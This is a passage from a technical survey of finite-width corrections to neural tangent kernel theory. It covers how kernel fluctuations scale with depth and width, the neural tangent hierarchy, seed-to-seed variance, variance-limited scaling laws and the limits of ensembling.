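where z′ⱼ is the weighted sum that neuron j of the layer below receives. If the layer below is held fixed, the zᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and the same variance,

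q = (2/n) Σⱼ φ(z′ⱼ)².

But q is itself random, because it depends on all the weights in earlier layers, and every neuron in the layer shares it. When q is large, all the neurons tend to receive large signals, some positive and some negative. The product of two neurons' signals still averages to zero, but their squares are positively correlated.

To see how random q is, write z′ⱼ = √q′ gⱼ, where q′ is the shared variance of the layer below and the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. For ReLU, φ(√q′ g) = √q′ φ(g), so

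q = q′ × A, with A = (2/n) Σⱼ φ(gⱼ)².

On average, half of the gⱼ are negative and contribute nothing, so φ(g)² has mean 1/2 and φ(g)⁴ has mean 3/2. The variance of φ(g)² is therefore 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The factor A has mean 1 and variance (4/n²) × n × 5/4 = 5/n, so E[A²] = 1 + 5/n.

Each layer has its own weights, so the factors of different layers are independent and the averages of their squares multiply. After L hidden layers,

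E[q²]/E[q]² = (1 + 5/n)^L.

Given q, the output f is Gaussian with variance q and fourth moment 3q². The ratio E[q²]/E[q]² therefore equals the normalised fourth moment of the output, E[f⁴]/(3E[f²]²), which is 1 if the output is Gaussian. With 20 hidden layers, this ratio is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 at width 100 and 1.005²⁰ ≈ 1.1 at width 1,000.

The relative variance of q is the ratio minus 1, so a ratio of 1.1 at width 1,000 means the standard deviation of q is still 32% of its mean.

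Roberts and Yaida do this calculation for linear networks, where φ leaves its input unchanged, and get 2/n per layer instead of 5/n. With ReLU, only about half of the neurons contribute to the average, which raises the variance to 4/n. The number of active neurons also varies by chance, which adds 1/n.

If depth and width grow together with L/n fixed at r, (1 + 5/n)^L approaches e^(5r). A network with 2,000 layers of width 10,000 therefore has a ratio of about 2.7, as does one with 20 layers of width 100. The order of the limits matters because the output becomes Gaussian as width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, but its fourth moment grows without bound as depth goes to infinity at a fixed width.

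The average of q is the same at every width, because A has mean 1. But q is a product of many random factors, so its distribution is skewed. At width 100 and depth 20, the typical network has a q about 0.6 times the average, and a minority of seeds have much larger values that raise the average.

### A kernel that differs from seed to seed

The NTK is built from the same signals and from gradients passed back through the same matrices. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) proved that for fully connected ReLU networks of depth L and width n, E[Θ(x, x)²]/E[Θ(x, x)]² grows as e^(5L/n), up to constant factors. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel remains random. This is consistent with the theorems of Jacot and colleagues, which keep the depth fixed.

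Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact limit of this ratio. If the input has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons per layer, it is

e^(5r)/(2r) × [1 − (1 − e^(−4r))/(4r)],

or about 1 + 3.7r for small r. The table applies this formula and the calculation for q to a network with 20 hidden layers. Spreads are standard deviations as a percentage of the mean.

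| Width | L/n | Normalised fourth moment | Spread of q | Correlation between squares of two neurons | Spread of Θ(x, x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.65 | 129% | 0.24 | 106% |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 32% | 0.045 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.01 | 10% | 0.005 | 9% |

Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, proved that for ReLU the mean of Θ(x, x) at a single input equals its infinite-width value at any width, so finite width affects only the spread around that mean. Experiments on sampled networks matched this result. The mean needs a finite-width correction when the two inputs differ, and for GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, it also needs one at a single input.

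These results assume the weight variance 2/n, which keeps signals at a constant average size. Larger weights make gradients grow with depth, and the kernel's spread then increases faster. Smaller weights make gradients shrink with depth, and Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that the kernel then becomes deterministic even when depth and width grow together. This gives little support to the kernel picture, because in the experiments in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) they had found that networks with shrinking gradients follow NTK theory but quickly become untrainable as they get deeper. The 2022 formulas explain those measurements, which covered widths from 50 to 500.

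### A hierarchy of kernels

At finite width the kernel also moves during training. Θ depends on the same parameters as the output, so the argument that led to the NTK also gives its rate of change:

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = −η Σⱼ H₃(x, x′, xⱼ) rⱼ, with H₃(x, x′, x″) = Σₚ ∂Θ(x, x′)/∂θₚ × ∂f(x″)/∂θₚ.

H₃, a kernel of three inputs, also changes during training, at a rate that depends on a kernel H₄ of four inputs, and so on without end. Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, named this system the neural tangent hierarchy, and Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, derived the same equations independently. The full hierarchy is as complicated as the network, but it is useful when the network is wide because the higher kernels are then small.

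The four-type toy network from the section on the mean-field limit shows the pattern exactly. Under kernel scaling, its active neurons give f = (1/√n) Σ vᵢwᵢ and Θ = (1/n) Σ (vᵢ² + wᵢ²) at the training input. Differentiating gives

H₃ = 4f/n, H₄ = 4Θ/n, H₅ = 16f/n², H₆ = 16Θ/n².

Each quantity in the hierarchy is 4/n times the one two steps below it. The output f starts at 0, so H₃ does too, and the kernel Θ doesn't change at first. As f grows, so does H₃, and Θ starts to rise. The equations for f and Θ keep Θ² − 4f²/n constant, so when f goes from 0 to 1, Θ goes from 1 to √(1 + 4/n), a rise of 1.98% at width 100.

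The general case works the same way. Huang and Yau proved that H₃ and H₄ are both of order 1/n at the start of training, up to logarithmic factors. Over a training time t, H₃ can therefore grow to at most about (1 + t)/n, which limits how fast Θ changes. Their theorem explains why Lee and colleagues had measured a drift of order 1/n when the proofs of the time gave only an upper bound of order 1/√n.

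Huang and Yau also proved that the hierarchy can be cut off by freezing the kernel with p inputs, for an even p, and solving the equations below it. The error at a fixed training time then shrinks roughly as 1/n^(p/2). They assume a fixed depth and smooth activation functions, and the guarantee holds only for training times up to about √n. They also showed that, with D training examples, training error falls exponentially if the width is at least of the order of D³, where earlier work needed D⁴. For 1,000 examples this still means a width of about a billion, so we can learn little from proofs of this kind about the networks people train.

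Dyer and Gur-Ari gave the first explicit formula for the kernel's drift at order 1/n. The formula needs only H₃ and H₄ at the start of training and the infinite-width residuals. For the toy network it gives a drift of 2/n, or 2% at width 100, compared with the exact 1.98%. Their general rule for how such averages shrink with width is a conjecture, which they proved for linear networks and a few other cases. In 2019 they tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. Under the conjecture, the average that determines how fast the kernel initially changes should fall as n^(−1). The measured exponents were −0.98 for linear, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh networks.

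Guillen and colleagues have since computed all the first-order corrections to the untrained network's statistics for arbitrary inputs. The corrected values matched averages over sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. This is good evidence that an expansion in 1/n works at small widths, though they tested only untrained networks.

Depth enters the drift as well as the starting kernel. Hanin and Nica studied the first training step on a single example with d₀ input dimensions. Relative to the kernel's mean and per unit of learning rate, the average change is of order

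L²/(n d₀) × e^(5L/n).

In a network of depth L and width n, the expected relative change in the tangent kernel after the first step of gradient descent falls as 1/n at fixed depth, as in the neural tangent hierarchy. When L/n is small, doubling the depth makes this change about four times larger. Hanin and Nica conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning", in which L/n is small enough for stable training but large enough for the kernel to adapt to the data.

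Roberts and Yaida go further and treat this movement as the reason that deep networks learn useful representations. In their account, increasing L/n makes neurons correlated enough to learn features but also makes the network's behaviour vary more between seeds, so they expect some intermediate ratio to be best. Their argument against infinite width applies only to kernel scaling, since infinitely wide networks under μP also learn features. The fluctuations are harder to avoid by changing the scaling, because μP gives the weights between hidden layers the same starting size as kernel scaling does, so the calculation of (1 + 5/n)^L still applies to those layers.

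### When the same matrix is used at every step

The factors A were independent because each layer's weights were drawn separately. A recurrent network instead multiplies its state, a list of n numbers, by the same matrix W at every step of a sequence. In the simplest case hₜ = W hₜ₋₁, and t steps correspond to t layers.

With infinite width, the reuse makes no difference. If the entries of W have variance 1/n, the average squared size of the state stays at its starting value, just as in a linear network with a new matrix in each layer. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, derived the exact value at finite width for complex Gaussian weights. Starting from an average squared size of 1, it is

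n/((t + 1)(t + 2)) × [∏ⱼ (1 + j/n) − ∏ⱼ (1 − j/n)], with j running from 0 to t + 1.

This stays close to 1 while t is much smaller than √n, then grows rapidly. The table gives its values at width 10,000, where √n is 100.

| Steps | Same matrix at every step | New matrix at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 300 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 400 | 177 | 1 |

A feedforward network with 400 layers of this width has an L/n of only 0.04, and its normalised fourth moment is about 1.08 by the linear calculation. In the recurrent network, even the average is wrong by a factor of 177.

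This happens because the same W is applied at every step, so its chance irregularities compound. If W happens to stretch one direction by 1%, the part of the state along that direction is 2.7 times larger after 100 steps and 54 times larger after 400. With a new matrix at each step, the stretched directions would differ and the effects would mostly average out.

Seleznova also proved that with real weights the growth is at least as large. In simulations, the growth was faster in recurrent networks with ReLU than in linear ones, while the matching feedforward networks stayed near 1. The analysis covers only random starting weights, not the special ones that designers of long-sequence models often choose. It shows that "wide" has no fixed meaning, since a width of 10,000 is ample for a feedforward network with 100 layers but marginal for a recurrent network that reads 100 items.

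### The reply from the infinite-width side

Those who favour the infinite-width limits can accept all of these calculations and answer that the ratio L/n is small in the networks people use. Their opponents concede much of this. Hanin and Nica point out that typical convolutional networks are much wider than they are deep, and that fully connected ReLU networks don't train stably unless L/n is fairly small. Roberts and Yaida likewise say that most practical networks have small ratios, and conclude that the first correction is enough. (They left the experimental checks of their formulas out of the book, so the tests by Dyer and Gur-Ari and by Guillen and colleagues carry more weight here.)

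The size of the corrections depends on the quantity measured. For a plain ReLU network with 32 hidden layers of 4,096 neurons, L/n is 0.008 and the normalised fourth moment is 1.04, but the spread of q is still 20% because it scales as the square root of L/n.

Part of that spread doesn't affect the final predictions, however. If a seed doubles the kernel for all inputs, the coefficients of kernel regression halve and its predictions stay the same, though the speed of training and the largest stable learning rate change. The final predictions do change when the ratios between the kernel's values on different pairs of inputs vary from seed to seed.

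Even this variation has a limited effect on averages over seeds. Solving the regression involves dividing by the kernel. If a kernel value is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, its average reciprocal is 1.01, so a 10% fluctuation shifts the average by 1%. Fluctuations of order 1/√n therefore produce shifts of order 1/n. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, confirmed this for the training and test error of networks in which only the output layer learns. But the approximation failed when regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients, was too weak for the size of the fluctuations. For example, if kernel values of 0.01 and 0.21 are equally likely, the average reciprocal is 52, while the reciprocal of the average is 9.

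Practical networks also contain parts that the plain calculation leaves out. With a residual connection, a linear layer turns h into h + βWh, where β is the strength of the new part. The relative variance that one layer adds to the squared length of the signal is

(4β² + 2β⁴)/(n(1 + β²)²),

compared with 2/n for a layer without the connection. With β = 1 this is 1.5/n, which is a small improvement. With β = 1/√L, the total over all L layers is only about 4/n, whatever the depth. At width 100 and depth 20, the relative variance is 0.49 without residual connections, 0.35 with β = 1 and 0.04 with β = 1/√20. Roberts and Yaida also find that residual connections raise the ratio of depth to width at which a network still works. Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, extended the rules for scaling with width to convolutional networks and networks with such connections.

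Layer normalisation rescales each layer's signals to a standard size, which removes the shared random factor q before it can build up. Some randomness remains, because gradients still pass back through every weight matrix and their sizes fluctuate from layer to layer.

A small ratio of depth to width, L/n, doesn't by itself guarantee a fixed kernel, especially over long training. Huang and Yau's bound on the kernel's rate of change grows with time, so the bound on its total movement is about t²/(2n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, at width 10,000 the bound is 0.005 for t = 10 but 0.5 for t = 100. The true drift can be much smaller, since with squared error the kernel stops moving once the residuals vanish.

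## How fast the randomness from initialisation shrinks with width

Widening a network makes its trained predictions depend less on the seed, but under kernel scaling some of that dependence remains at every width because the typical size of the untrained function f₀ doesn't change. The dependence that shrinks comes from the neural tangent kernel Θ, which varies from seed to seed at any finite width but varies less in wider networks.

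### The untrained function and the kernel

An infinitely wide trained network predicts the kernel regression on the targets plus a remainder of its random start, f₀(x) − Σⱼ aⱼ f₀(xⱼ). Here aⱼ is the weight that kernel regression gives to training example j, which depends only on Θ and on the inputs. The mean over seeds is the kernel regression, and Lee and colleagues derived the variance:

K(x, x) − 2 Σⱼ aⱼ K(x, xⱼ) + Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼ aₖ K(xⱼ, xₖ),

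where K is the covariance of the untrained outputs. Neither the width n nor the targets appear in this formula. Only the position of x relative to the training inputs matters. For the two training inputs 60° apart, training removes most of the variance at the halfway point. At the input directly opposite, the variance is 0.504, against 0.5 before training, so training has removed none of it.

At finite width the weights aⱼ are random too, because they depend on the network's own kernel. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, gave a heuristic argument for how much the kernel varies. If neurons contributed to the kernel independently, its variance would be of order 1/n, as in the network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, neurons in the same layer are not quite independent, but the covariance between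 two contributions is only of order 1/n³. There are about n² pairs, so together they add another term of order 1/n, which can change the constant in front but not the exponent.

A network with one hidden layer, trained on a single example with target 1, shows both effects. At an input 60° from the example, the mean prediction at infinite width is 0.47. The table gives the standard deviation around this mean from each source, ignoring the small drift of the kernel during training.

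| Width | From the untrained function | From the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.007 |

Increasing the width 100-fold reduces the kernel's contribution by a factor of ten. This contribution is also proportional to the target, so with a target of 10 it would be 0.66 at width 100, while the untrained function would still contribute 0.57.

Measurements in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (2025) agree with this picture of the kernel. The paper studies networks that physicists fit to data on the momentum of a proton's constituents. Across 100 random initialisations, the kernel's overall size and individual eigenvalues varied less in larger networks.

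### Centring

To study only the randomness that comes from the kernel, researchers often centre the network by training f(x) − f₀(x) instead of f(x), where f₀ is the untrained function. Every network then starts with output 0 at every input, so the untrained function adds nothing to the trained prediction. All infinitely wide networks therefore make the same prediction as kernel regression.

Centring matters most when the output scale is large. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, multiplied the output by a factor α and compared networks with and without centring. At large α, centring greatly reduced the test error, because an uncentred network starts from a large random function that training only partly corrects. At small α, centring made no difference, because the network has to grow its output far beyond f₀ to fit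 the data.

Someone who uses an ensemble's spread to measure uncertainty may want to keep the untrained function, or even add to it. Lee and colleagues had noticed that the untrained function has covariance K, but training follows Θ. In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) corrected this mismatch by adding to each network a fixed random function with the missing covariance, Θ − K. The trained networks are then draws from the Gaussian process with covariance Θ, conditioned on the data. In the running example, this raises the standard deviation at the halfway point from 0.13 to 0.36. He and colleagues proved that, in the infinite-width limit, their ensembles are always at least as cautious as ordinary ones.

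### A theorem with strong assumptions

*A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Brady Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to prove that initialisation variance vanishes as width grows. (Radford Neal, known for the Gaussian-process limit, is a different person.) Neal and colleagues also measured bias and variance in networks with one hidden layer. Both fell as the width grew, even with only 100 MNIST training images, whereas textbooks taught that larger models have less bias but more variance.

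They also split the variance into two parts. The first is the variance over seeds for a fixed training set, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance of the seed-averaged prediction across training sets. They estimated both by training 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds on each of ten training sets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the variance over seeds fell with width once the networks were large enough to fit the data. The variance over training sets rose slowly and then levelled off. The trend was different when they varied depth instead of width.

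Their theorem concerns the variance over seeds. Suppose a network has P parameters, each starting from a Gaussian with variance 1/P. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the prediction, meaning that moving the parameters by a distance t changes the prediction by at most Λt. Then

variance over seeds ≤ C × 2Λ²/P,

where C is a universal constant. The proof assumes that the parameter space splits into a small subspace, fixed by the task, and a large remainder. The loss does not depend on the remainder, so training leaves it at its random starting values. Within the small subspace, training always ends at the same point, whatever the start. All the randomness then comes from the remainder, and a function of very many small independent Gaussian numbers varies little if no small movement can change it much.

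Linear models with more parameters than examples satisfy both assumptions. In the model f(x) = a x₁ + b x₂ from the first section, training always ends with a + b = 2 and does not change a − b. If a and b start with variance 1/2, the prediction at (1, 0) has variance 1/4.

Neural networks only partly satisfy the theorem's assumptions. In the kernel regime, each step of gradient descent is a combination of D vectors, the gradients of the output at the D training inputs. Training therefore moves the parameters in at most D directions and leaves the others unchanged, as the theorem requires. But these directions depend on the starting weights, so both the directions and the point where training ends vary with the seed. This variation is the kernel fluctuation, which the theorem assumes is absent. Neal and colleagues called their assumptions strong, and pointed to experiments in which networks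 learned mainly along a few directions.

The bound also goes to zero only if Λ grows more slowly than √P, which depends on the scaling. For the network with one hidden layer and inputs of length 1, we can estimate Λ from the gradient at the starting weights. Under kernel scaling, Λ² is about P, so the bound is about 2C at every width. It could not be smaller, because the untrained function does not shrink as width grows. Under mean-field scaling, Λ² is smaller by a factor of n, so the bound becomes 2C/n. The theorem is therefore compatible with the measured decline but doesn't explain it for networks with kernel scaling.

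### Odd and even digits: the measured exponents

The most detailed measurements of the decline come from Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019). They trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image reduced to its first ten principal components, which makes the task harder. The networks had five hidden layers of equal width and trained on 10,000 images for up to two million steps, stopping earlier if the loss reached zero. At each size, from under a thousand to over six million parameters, the researchers trained 20 networks from different seeds and tested them on 50,000 other images.

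They report network size as the number of parameters P. At fixed depth, P grows as the square of the width n, because most weights sit in the n × n matrices between hidden layers. A quantity that falls as P^(−1/4) therefore falls as n^(−1/2), and one that falls as P^(−1/2) falls as 1/n.

The typical distance between one network's output and the average over seeds fell as P^(−1/4). This matches the exponent expected from the kernel argument, because the starting kernel's 1/√n fluctuation is larger than its drift during training and carries over to the trained function. Making the network four times as wide takes 16 times as many parameters and halves the spread.

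The excess test error over an infinitely large network fell roughly as P^(−1/2). For squared error this would follow directly, since the excess is the variance, the square of the spread. Classification error is less direct, because a change in the output matters only if it changes the sign. A fluctuation in the output shifts the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the output is zero, by a proportional distance. Shifts in the two directions are about equally likely, so their first-order effects on the error cancel, leaving an effect that grows with the square of the shift.

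Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line as Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of cases. Moving it by 0.2 adds 0.5 percentage points of error, and moving it by 0.4 adds 1.9, about four times as much, so the added error grows roughly as the square of the shift. Geiger and colleagues tested this quadratic rule by averaging different numbers of networks. The distance between the boundary of an average of M networks and that of a very large ensemble fell as 1/√M, and the excess error fell as 1/M.

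Their fitted curve for the test error of a single network is

0.054 + 6.4 P^(−1/2) − 49 P^(−3/4).

The formula gives 6.6% at 100,000 parameters, 5.9% at one million and 5.6% at six million, approaching 5.4%. The last term is a correction that cancels over 40% of the middle term at 100,000 parameters. The 5.4% is also a fitted number. When Geiger and colleagues fitted the exponent for the gap between single networks and the 20-network average, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5. The measurements are consistent with the predicted exponents but would not be enough to identify them without the theory.

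The averages are the stronger evidence that variance is responsible. The error of the 20-network average was nearly flat at all sizes beyond the interpolation threshold, while the error of single networks kept falling towards that level. If extra width had mainly improved what the typical network learns, the average would have improved too. Instead, averages were slightly better just beyond the threshold than at very large sizes, as discussed in the section "Whether many small networks can replace one wide network".

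In theory, the untrained function f₀ puts a floor under the spread, so the P^(−1/4) decline must eventually stop. Geiger and colleagues didn't centre their networks in the main runs, but argued that training on 10,000 images removed nearly all of f₀ near the test images, leaving the floor too low to measure. They also trained centred networks and saw no qualitative difference. With few data, or at inputs unlike the training set, the floor would be much higher.

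### Why the variance spikes at the interpolation threshold

As the networks grew, the test error fell, rose to a sharp peak at the size where they could first fit all the training data, and then fell again. Mikhail Belkin and co-workers called this shape double descent. Variance between seeds again causes the peak, and a linear model on random features shows how.

Suppose that two training examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and targets 1 and 2, and the model has two weights, a and b. The first example forces a = 1, and the second then forces b = 10. At a new input with features (0, 1), the prediction is 10. If another seed had produced 0.05 in place of 0.1, the prediction would be 20, and with −0.1 it would be −10. In each case only one pair of weights fits the data, and small random changes in the features cause large changes in the prediction.

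If we add a third feature that is 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, gradient descent from zero weights relies almost entirely on it, and b is only about 0.1. Changing the original 0.1 to 0.05 or −0.1 now moves b by at most 0.2. The problem also eases when the model has fewer weights than examples, because it cannot fit every example exactly and its weights are a compromise among them.

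Geiger and colleagues made a similar argument for the squared hinge loss they used, which is zero once the output has the right sign and is at least 1 in size. A network slightly larger than the threshold size P* can separate the classes only by a margin that is tiny compared with its typical output. To bring that margin up to 1, training has to scale up the whole function. The margin should grow in proportion to P − P*, so the output size should grow as 1/(P − P*) near the threshold. The measured outputs fit this law, although they adjusted P* to get the best straight line. Shorter training reduced the peak, since the outputs had less time to grow.

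Averaging is therefore least useful at the threshold, where the variance is too large for averaging 20 networks to remove. The P^(−1/4) and P^(−1/2) scalings hold only well beyond the threshold.

### The same decline with feature learning

The kernel explains the 1/n decline in variance only if the kernel stays fixed during training. In the 2020 study with the output factor α, Geiger and colleagues tested whether the decline persists when the kernel changes. They trained centred networks with three hidden layers to sort pictures of clothes into two groups, and varied α over 11 orders of magnitude. The product α√n determined the regime, as Chizat and colleagues' argument about output scale implies. Large values gave the kernel regime and small ones gave feature learning. Holding α fixed gives kernel scaling, and letting α fall as 1/√n gives mean-field scaling.

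In both regimes, the variance over seeds fell as 1/n, where n is the width, and the error of the 20-network average hardly depended on width. Geiger and colleagues attribute the decline in variance under feature learning to the central limit theorem, because a finite network averages over n neurons while the infinite one takes an exact average over the population.

This result also explains a puzzling finding from 2019 that, at a fixed α, the averages performed best at a moderate width. As n grows at fixed α, α√n grows too, and the network passes from feature learning into the kernel regime, so the averages at different widths were estimating different limits.

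With 10,000 training images, the networks in the kernel regime were not wide enough to show the 1/n law, and Geiger and colleagues had to cut the training set to 1,000 to see it. Their data suggest that the variance in this regime grows roughly as √D. Networks with nine hidden layers had a higher error than networks with three, but the ensemble averages were about equally good, as one would expect if fluctuations build up with depth.

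Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, derived the 1/n law under mean-field scaling from the equations for the infinite network. They also calculated how the variance evolves during training. With one training example and a fixed kernel, the calculation is short. The residual shrinks as e^(−Θt), and a seed with a slightly larger Θ learns slightly faster. If Θ has mean 1 and variance 3/n, the standard deviation of the residual is about

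t e^(−t) √(3/n).

At width 100 it rises to 0.064 at t = 1 and falls to 0.006 by t = 5. At a training input, the kernel's randomness therefore affects the output mid-training and then fades, while at new inputs some of the effect remains. For networks with one hidden layer, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that stronger feature learning reduced the final variance. In deeper networks, strong feature learning could make the kernel's variance accumulate from layer to layer. In their 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks varied less between seeds when they were wider or learned features more strongly. But narrow networks also learned at a different speed from wide ones, even after averaging, which is a bias rather than variance.

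### More data makes the variance matter sooner

Even at a width of thousands, whether a variance of order 1/n is negligible depends on what else contributes to the error. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fit polynomials, a task for which theory gives the error of the infinitely wide network as about 1/D². For each setting, they trained 400 centred networks, one for every combination of 20 training sets and 20 seeds, and looked for the number of examples at which the seed caused half of the error.

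That number grew only as √n, because the two errors, 1/D² and 1/n, match when D = √n. Ignoring constants, this is about 32 examples at width 1,000 and 100 at width 10,000. Beyond that point, more data kept improving the infinitely wide network, while the error of a single finite network levelled off. Averaging 20 networks removed much of this error.

The exponent depends on the task. If the infinite-width error fell as 1/√D, as it might for a harder problem, the same calculation would give D = n². Atanasov and colleagues also found that feature learning delayed the crossover. They saw the same pattern in wide residual networks on CIFAR images, where networks in the kernel regime did worse than networks that learned features, but gained more from averaging.

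### Variance-limited scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas, usually power laws, that relate a network's test loss to its size or to the amount of training data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, built the 1/n decline into a general account of them. If the data are fixed and the network widens, the loss should approach its infinite-width value as

loss(n) − loss(∞) ∝ 1/n.

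The argument requires only that the infinite-width limit exists and that the loss depends smoothly on the predictions. At width n, the variance over seeds and the shift of the average prediction are both of order 1/n, as *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) notes for mean-field scaling, so both change the expected loss by an amount of order 1/n. Bahri and colleagues call this scaling variance-limited. Its exponent should be the same for every architecture and data set. In a deep network the exponent is 1 in the width but 1/2 in the number of parameters, as in the parity experiment. In a linear model it is 1 in the number of parameters.

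When there is so much data that only the network's size limits its performance, the loss falls by a different law, called resolution-limited scaling. The network acts as if it divided the input space into ever smaller regions as it grows, and the exponent depends on the effective dimension of the data.

In 2021 they tested the 1/n law on networks with two hidden layers, widths from 64 to 11,585 and only 100 training examples. The measured exponents agreed closely with 1 across several data sets, two activation functions and two losses. For each of 50 seeds, they estimated loss(∞) by training the network's linearisation around the same starting weights, then subtracted this estimate from the network's loss. The linearisation has the same untrained function and starting kernel as the network, so the subtraction removes both sources of initialisation variance discussed above. The remaining difference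 comes from the kernel's movement during training, which is also of order 1/n. The experiment therefore confirms that wide networks approach their linearisations at the predicted rate, but it is weaker evidence about differences between seeds than the Geiger experiments.

Work since 2025 has used the idea more often than it has tested it. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted an exponent of about 1 for the loss of chemistry models against model size, and took this as a sign of variance-limited scaling. But if size means the number of parameters, Bahri and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 only for linear models and 1/2 for deep networks, so the agreement may be a coincidence of how size was measured.

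*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compares the scalings more directly. Networks trained with noisy gradient descent under kernel scaling gave different results at different widths, while networks under μP stayed close to the infinite-width prediction. Both scalings have 1/√n fluctuations. When the width is comparable to the number of training examples, the kernels are too far from their limits for small corrections to describe them.

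Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to the largest models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that laws that hold either data or parameters fixed have limited relevance, because developers keep increasing both. But *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) shows that in linear models the two kinds of scaling occur together, with the loss following a resolution-limited law in the scarcer resource and a variance-limited law in the more plentiful one. A developer who runs out of new text but not computing power, the situation that Kim and colleagues studied, would then find that extra width reduces the loss mainly by reducing the variance.

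## Whether many small networks can replace one wide network

Averaging separately trained networks removes initialisation variance, but it can replace extra width only if the average converges to the function that the wide network learns. An ensemble averages predictions, whereas in a wide network with kernel scaling, groups of neurons train together and the network's tangent kernel is the average of the groups' kernels.

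### Averaging predictions and averaging kernels

For example, two small networks start from output 0 and are trained on one example with target 1. Their kernels at that input stay fixed at 0.5 and 1.5. After training time t, a network with kernel Θ outputs 1 − e^(−Θt). If the two are trained separately, their outputs at t = 1 are 0.393 and 0.777, which average 0.585. If they are trained jointly as halves of one network, its kernel is the mean of theirs, 1, and its output at t = 1 is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632.

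| Training time | Average of two separate networks | One joint network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The ensemble lags because a kernel 0.5 below the mean slows learning more than one 0.5 above the mean speeds it up. The kernels in this example vary far more than those of most real networks. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the kernel's standard deviation is 0.17 at width 100, and the average of many such networks lags behind the infinitely wide one by about 0.006 at t = 1. At width 10,000 the gap is about 0.00006.

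As training continues, the gap between the ensemble and the joint network closes at the training input, but it may remain at other inputs. The final prediction at a new input depends on the kernel between that input and the training example, divided by the kernel of the example with itself. Suppose the target is 1, the first network's kernels are 0.4 and 0.5, and the second's are 0.6 and 1.5. The ratios are then 0.8 and 0.4, and the ensemble averages them to predict 0.6. The joint network averages the kernels before dividing, so it predicts 0.5/1 = 0.5.

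### Infinite ensembles of random-feature models

Such gaps might cancel when averaged over many seeds. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied this for random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose input weights are random and fixed, so that only the output weights are trained. Their main theorem is that if each model has more neurons than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble of them makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model, at every input. By this result, adding width beyond this interpolation threshold changes only the variance of a model's predictions.

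With one training example x₁ and target 1, the proof is short enough to follow. Write φᵢ(x) for the output of neuron i. A model trained from zero output weights predicts

f(x) = Σᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x₁) / Σᵢ φᵢ(x₁)².

Now split each neuron's output at the new input into a part proportional to its output at the training input and a remainder,

φᵢ(x) = a φᵢ(x₁) + eᵢ, with a = K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁).

This choice of a makes the product eᵢ φᵢ(x₁) average to zero over random neurons. Substituting it gives

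f(x) = a + Σᵢ eᵢ φᵢ(x₁) / Σᵢ φᵢ(x₁)².

The first term, a, is the prediction of the infinitely wide model and is the same for every seed. The theorem therefore holds if the second term averages to zero. This happens when the neurons' outputs are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, as earlier analyses assumed, because the remainder eᵢ is then independent of φᵢ(x₁).

Dern and colleagues wanted to drop the Gaussian assumption, since the outputs of ReLU neurons are not Gaussian. They argue that it is enough for eᵢ φᵢ(x₁) to average to zero, because dividing by a number above 1 only makes a term smaller. This does not hold in general, because the denominator also contains φᵢ(x₁). The division shrinks some terms more than others, so terms that cancelled before it may not cancel afterward.

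In a small example, half of all possible neurons output 1 at the training input, the other half output 2, and every neuron outputs 1 at the new input. Then K(x₁, x₁) is 2.5 and K(x, x₁) is 1.5, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0.6. A model with two neurons predicts 1, 0.6 or 0.5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so an infinite ensemble of these models predicts 0.675. These neurons satisfy the theorem's stated conditions. At width 100, however, the ensemble predicts 0.601, and single models vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.016.

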